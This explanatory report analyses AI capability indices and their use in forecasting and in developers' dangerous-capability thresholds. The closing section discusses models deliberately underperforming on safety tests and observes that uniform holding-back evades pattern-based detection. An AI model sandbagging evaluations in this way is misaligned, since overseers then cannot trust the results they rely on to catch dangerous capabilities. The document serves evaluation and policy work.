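Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts. If progress has been slower elsewhere, the recent slope of the ECI is too steep for forecasts about areas such as management or legal advice. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they could all reflect the same change in training.

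Several curves that bend upwards fitted nearly as well as the two straight lines. The choice matters much more for distant targets than for near ones. In an illustrative case, the index now rises by 15 points a year, and that pace either stays constant or grows by 3 points a year each year. The index reaches a target 30 points away in 2 years on the straight line and 1.7 years on the curve. It reaches a target 90 points away in 6 years on the straight line and 4.2 years on the curve.

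In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist gives a reason to prefer straight-line forecasts. The 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI, whose faster-improving models took over the top of the index. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this account, each company sped up once, perhaps by adopting the same kind of training, and the two speed-ups are no reason to expect a third.

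Epoch AI's scores broadly fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. The second rate is about 1.7 times the first, somewhat less than double, and the ratio depends on where one divides the two periods.

Developers also keep their own versions of the index. OpenAI reports one in *Research acceleration* (2026), and METR used Anthropic's when it assessed the company in autumn 2026. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), METR's chart had a trend of 29 points a year. The website Globaia reports that this is higher than Anthropic's own figure mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data well. Fitting a single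 line through a one-off jump like this would make the future pace look too fast.

These indices also differ in content. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives more of the movement at the top of Epoch AI's.

The table shows how much the choice of trend affects the wait for a 30-point gain, assuming that Anthropic's version uses the same unit as the ECI.

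| Trend | Points a year | Years to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with data from before 2023 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, data from 2023 on | 13 | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models only | 14 | 2.1 |
| ECI, February to November 2026 | 23 | 1.3 |
| METR's chart of Anthropic's models | 29 | 1.0 |

### Pretraining loss as a cross-check

One measure of progress uses no exam questions at all. Before any other training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

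loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25 per cent would have a loss of 1.39. Its perplexity would be e^1.39, or 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. The measure doesn't need graders, a human reference group or translation.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the decline in loss sped up sharply in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity rose from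 2 per cent to 14 per cent.

The ECI shows a much smaller change around the same date. The leading score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to February 2026 and by about 23 a year from then until November, or 1.6 times as fast. The two ratios needn't match, because nobody knows how many points of capability a given fall in loss corresponds to. The loss data make it more plausible that the recent rise in the index is real, but they don't justify multiplying the index's slope by seven.

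The acceleration may also be temporary. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it will produce forecast dates that are too early. Comparable figures from other developers would help to test this, and Anthropic has begun to supply some. Kaplan (2026) published that company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

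Loss also depends on a norm, the text that testers choose. OpenAI measured loss on its own codebase, so the results show how well models predict one company's software and are weak evidence about medicine or Hindi. The measure can also drift, since a model trained on more code of a similar style should predict that codebase better even if it has improved at nothing else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public datasets of different years. They judged that loss on a fixed text couldn't fairly compare models with different training data, so they used benchmarks instead. They found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs.

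As Kaplan notes, the measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, those 22 points are about a year and a half of progress. When an index rises and the loss stays flat, the rise may come from RL that made the models more capable or from practice with the tests, and we can't tell which from the loss.

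### When models will pass groups of people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's index of four abilities, which treats groups of people as test-takers, also forecasts when the best score on each ability will pass each group's score. The lab made these forecasts by extending the best scores at the pace of the latest year and a half. Of ten runs of the fit, six reached one solution and four reached another, and both solutions describe the observed scores equally well.

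In the six runs, the best models would pass the committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they would reach the level of the experts by spring 2027 and that of the top performers by mid-2028. The other four runs placed the human groups much lower on agentic tasks (by 2.71 units on average) and higher on puzzles (by 0.71). In those four runs, models would soon be ahead of every group on agentic tasks but would take longer to catch up on puzzles.

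The estimates for the best models hardly differed between the two solutions. The forecast dates moved because the human lines moved, and those lines depend on only a few measurements. An error in the target affects the forecast wait as much as an equal error in the model's level. If the human group's true level is 5 points higher than the fit places it, the gap is 5 points wider.

Averaging the ten runs would produce dates that neither solution supports, so publishing both sets, as the lab did, is better. The 95 per cent ranges are wide even within the six runs, and some extend to 2035. New results can also quickly make such dates obsolete, as the latest ARC-AGI-2 scores may already have done to the date for experts on puzzles.

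### How the wording of a threshold moves the date

Forecast dates for human-level AI also differ because people are forecasting different events. One forecaster might predict when AI will outperform professionals in half of all occupations, and another when it will do so in every occupation.

The word "every" greatly affects the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability needed across 500 occupations follows a bell curve with an average of 180 index points and a standard deviation of 15, and that the best model is at 174 and gains 15 points a year.

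| Wording | Points needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the occupations | 180 | 0.4 years |
| Nine in ten | 199 | 1.7 years |
| Every occupation | About 225 | 3.4 years |

The last row depends on the single hardest occupation, for which there may be no benchmark at all.

A 2020 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, about when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system, shows how a threshold can become dated. To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score at least 90 per cent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It also has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

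Those tasks reflect what looked hard for machines in 2020, and the SAT percentile refers to American pupils. The question also limits how many SAT papers the training data may contain, which outsiders can rarely check. A model could therefore have the required abilities for years before anyone could show that it met every condition. The forecast date for this question depends partly on when somebody decides to run these tests.

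### Reporting a range across index versions

A forecaster can carry these errors through to the date in six steps:

1. Describe the target in terms that don't change when the index does, such as scores on named benchmarks or the results of a well-described group of people.
2. Calculate the gap and the pace on several versions of the index: the published one, one without benchmarks that have drifted, one that scores each model only on benchmarks older than the model, and one with a different curve.
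3. Apply the same range of drift to the gap and the pace together.
4. Fit more than one kind of trend to each version, and test each trend on later releases that it hasn't seen.
5. Report the earliest and latest dates with the assumptions behind them, and give the random error separately.
6. Save the forecast with the version of the index, so that later scores can be converted to the same scale.

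In the second step, the scores may not favour any one curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, it fit just as well (an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864). For the fourth step, Epoch AI compared predictions mainly over the following six months. In some tests, it also filled in the days between record-setting models with a straight line, because a company that splits one improvement into several releases can otherwise appear to progress faster.

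The next table applies the third step to a target 30 points away, using three slopes from the trends above. The drift of 3 points a year over three years is illustrative.

| Pace of the index | 3 points a year of real gain missed | No bias | 3 points a year of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 1.6 years | 3.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 14 points a year | 1.2 years | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |
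| 23 points a year | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

The nine dates range from ten months to more than five and a half years away. The versions aren't a random sample, so it would be a mistake to average the dates or call their range a 90 per cent interval. Drift matters most in the top row, where it makes up almost a third of the apparent pace, compared with about an eighth in the bottom row. Checking the benchmarks for drift is therefore most useful to forecasters who think progress is slow.

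## Using scores to trigger dangerous-capability thresholds

Errors in a capability index can also affect when companies and regulators take precautions. Several AI developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to holding back any model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards in place even during development. Such policies now also have a legal role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

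### Fixed, relative and dated thresholds

A fixed threshold is a level set in advance. A relative threshold depends on how a model compares with the best current ones, and a dated threshold depends on how it compares with the tools or models of a particular year. The table gives examples from the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's April 2025 policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones.

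| Kind | Text | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training |
| Fixed | Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons |
| Relative | EU AI Act | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Relative | Anthropic | A public model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks the company has publicly analysed |
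| Dated | OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Dated | Anthropic | The ability to replace rare specialists in developing new weapons, compared with a world that has only the AI models of 2023 |
| Dated | METR | General capability at the level of the best models of early 2024 |

None of these texts sets a threshold in index points. But anyone who applies them has to decide what counts as "more capable" or "most advanced", and an index is a convenient way to do so.

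A fixed threshold becomes outdated when the relation between the measure and the danger changes. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power, so a model just under the EU's limit today can be far more capable than one just over it in 2023. A fixed index score has the same weakness as the IQ cut-offs in American death-penalty law, because it stays the same when the scale changes. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* gives a score of 161.29 for Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI in June 2026. By September, after the company had added data and refitted the index, the score was 159.46. The model had not changed, but it would have met a trigger set at 160 in June and no longer met it in September.

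Relative thresholds are less affected by errors that apply equally to every model, because such errors cancel. But they rise with the frontier, so a model that can give instructions for making a pathogen may drop below the threshold when a stronger model appears, even though it is no less dangerous. Comparing a weaker model with one already assessed is efficient, but it carries forward any mistakes in the earlier assessment. For example, in May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remained low given its safeguards.

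A baseline fixed at a particular date prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous task with 2021 tools, that each of four successive models adds 4 percentage points, and that a rise of 10 points counts as meaningful help. No model reaches the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the third model does when compared with 2021, with a rise of 12 points.

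However, a dated baseline becomes harder to test against over time. Today's volunteers have used AI systems for years, so a control group without AI doesn't reproduce the conditions of 2021, and some of the 2023 models may no longer be available. It can also become too low to separate current models. The leading model is now 44 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, so METR's early-2024 example would cover many modest models. This is tolerable in METR's template because crossing the threshold leads to more thorough evaluations rather than a ban.

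### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model could cross it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

The February 2026 wording of the second condition referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that this meant doubling the rate at which aggregate capabilities improve, but that readers could mistake it for doubling researchers' productivity. Since July, the policy has required progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

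The choice of baseline can decide the result. Progress has already roughly doubled from its pace before the speed-up that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024, but doubling the later pace of about 16 ECI points a year would require about 32. The newer wording will also become harder to apply over time, because as AI takes over more of the research, nobody will collect new data on how fast people progress without it, and the baseline will increasingly be a guess.

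Anthropic added in July that steady or slowing progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if that progress would have been far slower without AI. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement but acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### How Anthropic looked for acceleration

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to help check Claude Mythos Preview against this threshold. The company adapted Epoch AI's code and combined Epoch AI's public results with its own, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's data, but most of the benchmarks were internal to Anthropic.

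AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The two sets of results share few models and benchmarks, so the link between them is weak, and the indices weight abilities differently. Both indices set the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but that fixes only one point on each scale. Claude Mythos 5.1 has an AECI of 162 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with extra safeguards, has an ECI of 164, but the similar scores don't show that a point means the same on both scales.

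Anthropic took its best models at each date, fitted one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this for three breakpoints. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, lists the slopes.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
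| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Whether progress had doubled therefore depends on the breakpoint. The highest ratio in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* is the least reliable, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Claude Mythos Preview. Over two months, a 3-point error in the newer model's score changes the slope by 18 points a year.

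An error of that size is plausible. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure the new model precisely, and the company says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. Its error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, so they don't account for any bias that most benchmarks share. A similar check by Ho and colleagues has the same limitation.

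Drift could push the ratio in either direction. Suppose the true pace rises from 15 to 25 points a year, a ratio of 1.67. If drift of 5 points a year begins at the breakpoint, the measured ratio is 30 / 15, or 2. If the same drift was present all along, the ratio is 30 / 20, or 1.5. A developer could raise a false alarm or miss a real acceleration, depending on when the drift began.

Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. It gave four reasons:

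- Staff said in interviews that the identifiable gains came from human research, without significant help from earlier models.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Claude Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much that model will speed up the next one.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power, and the company put the effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two.
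- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

The third reason can be checked for consistency. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the observed fourfold gain in productivity, or a factor of about 40. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. This is short of a doubling and leaves some room for error, but the exponent rests on the company's own estimate and could change if AI systems also learned to choose better experiments.

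The first reason matters most, but outsiders can't verify it. Anthropic withheld the details as sensitive, though it shared more of them with external reviewers. An index can show that progress has sped up, but establishing why requires other evidence. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### What the later models showed

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside commentary, raised the possibility that the jump was the start of a faster trend rather than a temporary boost.

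Scores for the next models suggested a one-off jump. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was modestly above Claude Mythos Preview and about as far above the old trend line as Preview had been. In September, Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 and Claude Mythos 5 at 159.46 in the same refit. A gain of 2.5 points in about three months is roughly 10 points a year, far below the 67 that the steepest line had implied. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards without making it steeper.

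The 95 per cent ranges for the two models, 158 to 169 and 156 to 165, overlap heavily, so three months of data can't rule out a somewhat faster trend. Epoch AI's index has since risen sharply, by 10 points from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2. Later refits may reduce this gain, but it is a good reason to repeat the test.

### Whether a general score can warn of a specific danger

A general index is a poor way to detect dangerous capabilities in a specialised model. Anthropic's August risk report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress. A trigger based on the index would have treated it as a minor update, but on a test of whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored much higher than Claude Mythos Preview's 54.8 per cent. thezvi suggests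 that Anthropic may have deliberately not trained Model 2 in a wide range of general skills.

Benchmarks described as safety tests don't necessarily solve the problem. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer systems. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, analysed WMDP and 15 other benchmarks, using the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions. It fitted an IRT model that allows for several abilities, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The two main abilities that emerged were general reasoning and safety.

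WMDP scores correlated negatively with general reasoning (−0.89) and did not correlate significantly with safety (0.21). The correlation with reasoning is negative because Ai2 counts refusing or failing to provide the dangerous knowledge as the desired response, so a model can score well because it lacks that knowledge. Averaging WMDP with tests of whether models refuse harmful requests would mix a lack of capability with good behaviour, and a model could look less safe simply because it had become better at reasoning.

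The strong correlation might seem to justify using a general index as an alarm after all. General reasoning accounts for 0.89², or 79 per cent, of the variation in WMDP scores. But correlations are weaker among models of similar ability. If *r* is the correlation in the whole group and *u* is the spread of reasoning ability in a narrower group as a share of the original spread, then

new correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

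If the leading models vary only a third as much as the original 100 (an illustrative figure), the size of the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.55. General reasoning would then explain only 30 per cent of the variance in hazardous knowledge among the leading models, which matter most. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, so the relation may also have changed since then.

One number can't fully describe safety behaviour either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance between models, while three explained 77 per cent. The three were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

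An index restricted to one domain tracks a specific danger better than a general index does. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working exploit for a software flaw, and found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance. Such an index still depends on which benchmarks exist, but mediocre scores in chemistry can't mask a model's strength in hacking.

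### Testing generality by domain

EU regulators also have to decide which models count as general-purpose. The AI Act's preamble gives a rough rule that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing capabilities instead. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

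They began with 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and reduced them to four domains to limit the burden on developers:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Evaluators would rate the demands of each question with ADeLe, estimate a model's level in each domain with reference to human performance, and combine the four results. Burden and colleagues compare several ways of combining them. For example, a model with illustrative levels of 4, 4, 4 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3.25, a geometric mean of 2.83 and a harmonic mean of 2.29. With a threshold of 3, the model would count as general-purpose only under the ordinary average. With a threshold of 2.5, it would also count under the geometric mean, but not under the harmonic mean.

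Burden and colleagues designed their approach to stay relevant for about two years and argue that regulators should keep revising the threshold numbers. This is sensible for a legal definition of generality, although each revision changes which models count as general. But a generality threshold would be a poor test of danger. A model that only designs proteins could fall below the threshold and still be hazardous, which is why METR's template excludes models specially trained on chemical or biological data from its simpler measures.

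### False alarms and missed alarms

In a hypothetical example, an index with a fixed trigger rises by 15 points a year. If drift has raised the scores by 5 points, the trigger fires four months early. If the index understates one developer's models by 3 points, perhaps because of the kind of bias that distorts gaps between developers, the trigger fires 2.4 months late for those models.

Triggering a capability threshold too early has drawbacks. When Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, most interfaces pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this made the newer model's performance on cybersecurity tests nearly identical to the older one's, so people who defend networks lose the benefit of the newer model along with attackers. Delays can also help less careful rivals, and Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer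 paused while others continued without strong protections.

A late alarm gives people 2.4 months to misuse a dangerous model. If the developer has published the model's weights, no later safeguard can bring them back. A catastrophe would be much worse than four months of unnecessary safeguards, but it is also less likely, because most models that come near a threshold will never cause one.

The two costs determine how cautious a trigger should be. If a false alarm costs F and a missed alarm costs M, a developer should act when the probability that the model is over the line exceeds

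F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm is 50 times as bad as a false one, the alarm should go off once the probability that the model has crossed the line reaches 1 / 51, or about 2 per cent. If the score's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and nothing else is known about the model, this happens when the score is about 6 points below the line. The trigger should therefore be set 6 points lower, and will on average fire about five months early even without drift. If the score is 3 points too low, half of that margin is used up.

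The ratio depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only starts a few weeks of extra testing, F is small and the margin should be wide. If it blocks a release, F is larger, and frequent false alarms may tempt the company to loosen the threshold or ignore it. Intermediate responses are also possible. For example, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but extended their safeguards anyway.

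### The index as a prompt for closer testing

Defenders of such indices can say that a score should only prompt a closer look, never decide anything by itself. Anthropic used this approach in 2024, when it turned its threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive independently into a checkpoint, which prompts further evaluation without automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

The defence works well against false alarms but not against missed dangerous models. Suppose an index wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless models and misses 10 per cent of dangerous ones, and direct tests wrongly flag 10 per cent and also miss 10 per cent. If the errors are independent and only flagged models get the direct tests, the false alarm rate falls to 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. But the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, because either the index or the direct tests can miss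 a dangerous model.

A high score should therefore be enough to trigger closer testing, but a low score alone should not justify skipping it. New specialised training or the passage of time should also trigger testing. Anthropic, for example, must publish a risk report every three to six months regardless of the index score. In its decisions on research automation, it has relied mainly on staff experience with the model and used the AECI as supporting evidence.

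These are the main tests that should follow an alarm.

| Danger | Direct tests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Trials that compare people with and without the model, attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help, and planning exercises | Evaluators can't safely build and test the resulting designs |
| Cyberattacks | Simulated networks and attacks on real software, with permission | Simulations often lack active defenders |
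| Automated AI research | Past problems from the company's own work, open-ended projects and records of daily use | Staff overestimate how much the model helps them |

The biology tests on Claude Mythos 5 show why the results still need judgement. In one exercise on plant disease, teams with general biologists outperformed teams with specialists in the field. Expert graders estimated that two days of work by a two-person team was worth 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic nevertheless placed the model just below the threshold, because it rarely produced new ideas and often failed to challenge flawed plans. A general index would not have shown this strength or these weaknesses.

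For AI research, Anthropic uses a test called CoBench, in which a model must use old snapshots of the company's code, logs and messages to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored less. METR tested the same model separately and found it strong on tasks with clear, frequent feedback but below expert level on those that required the most judgement.

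Direct tests can also understate ability. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed to complete one on industrial equipment. Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound because performance was still improving when the model reached its token limit. Testers should raise this limit until the results level off. They should also use a version of the model without its usual refusals.

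Testers should also check whether a model is holding back. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to act with exaggerated caution on some questions of a safety test, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This caught at least 80 per cent of cases, with the false-alarm rate set at 10 per cent. A model that holds back equally on every question leaves no such pattern. Detecting that requires an earlier measurement of the same model, which testers don't have for a new model.
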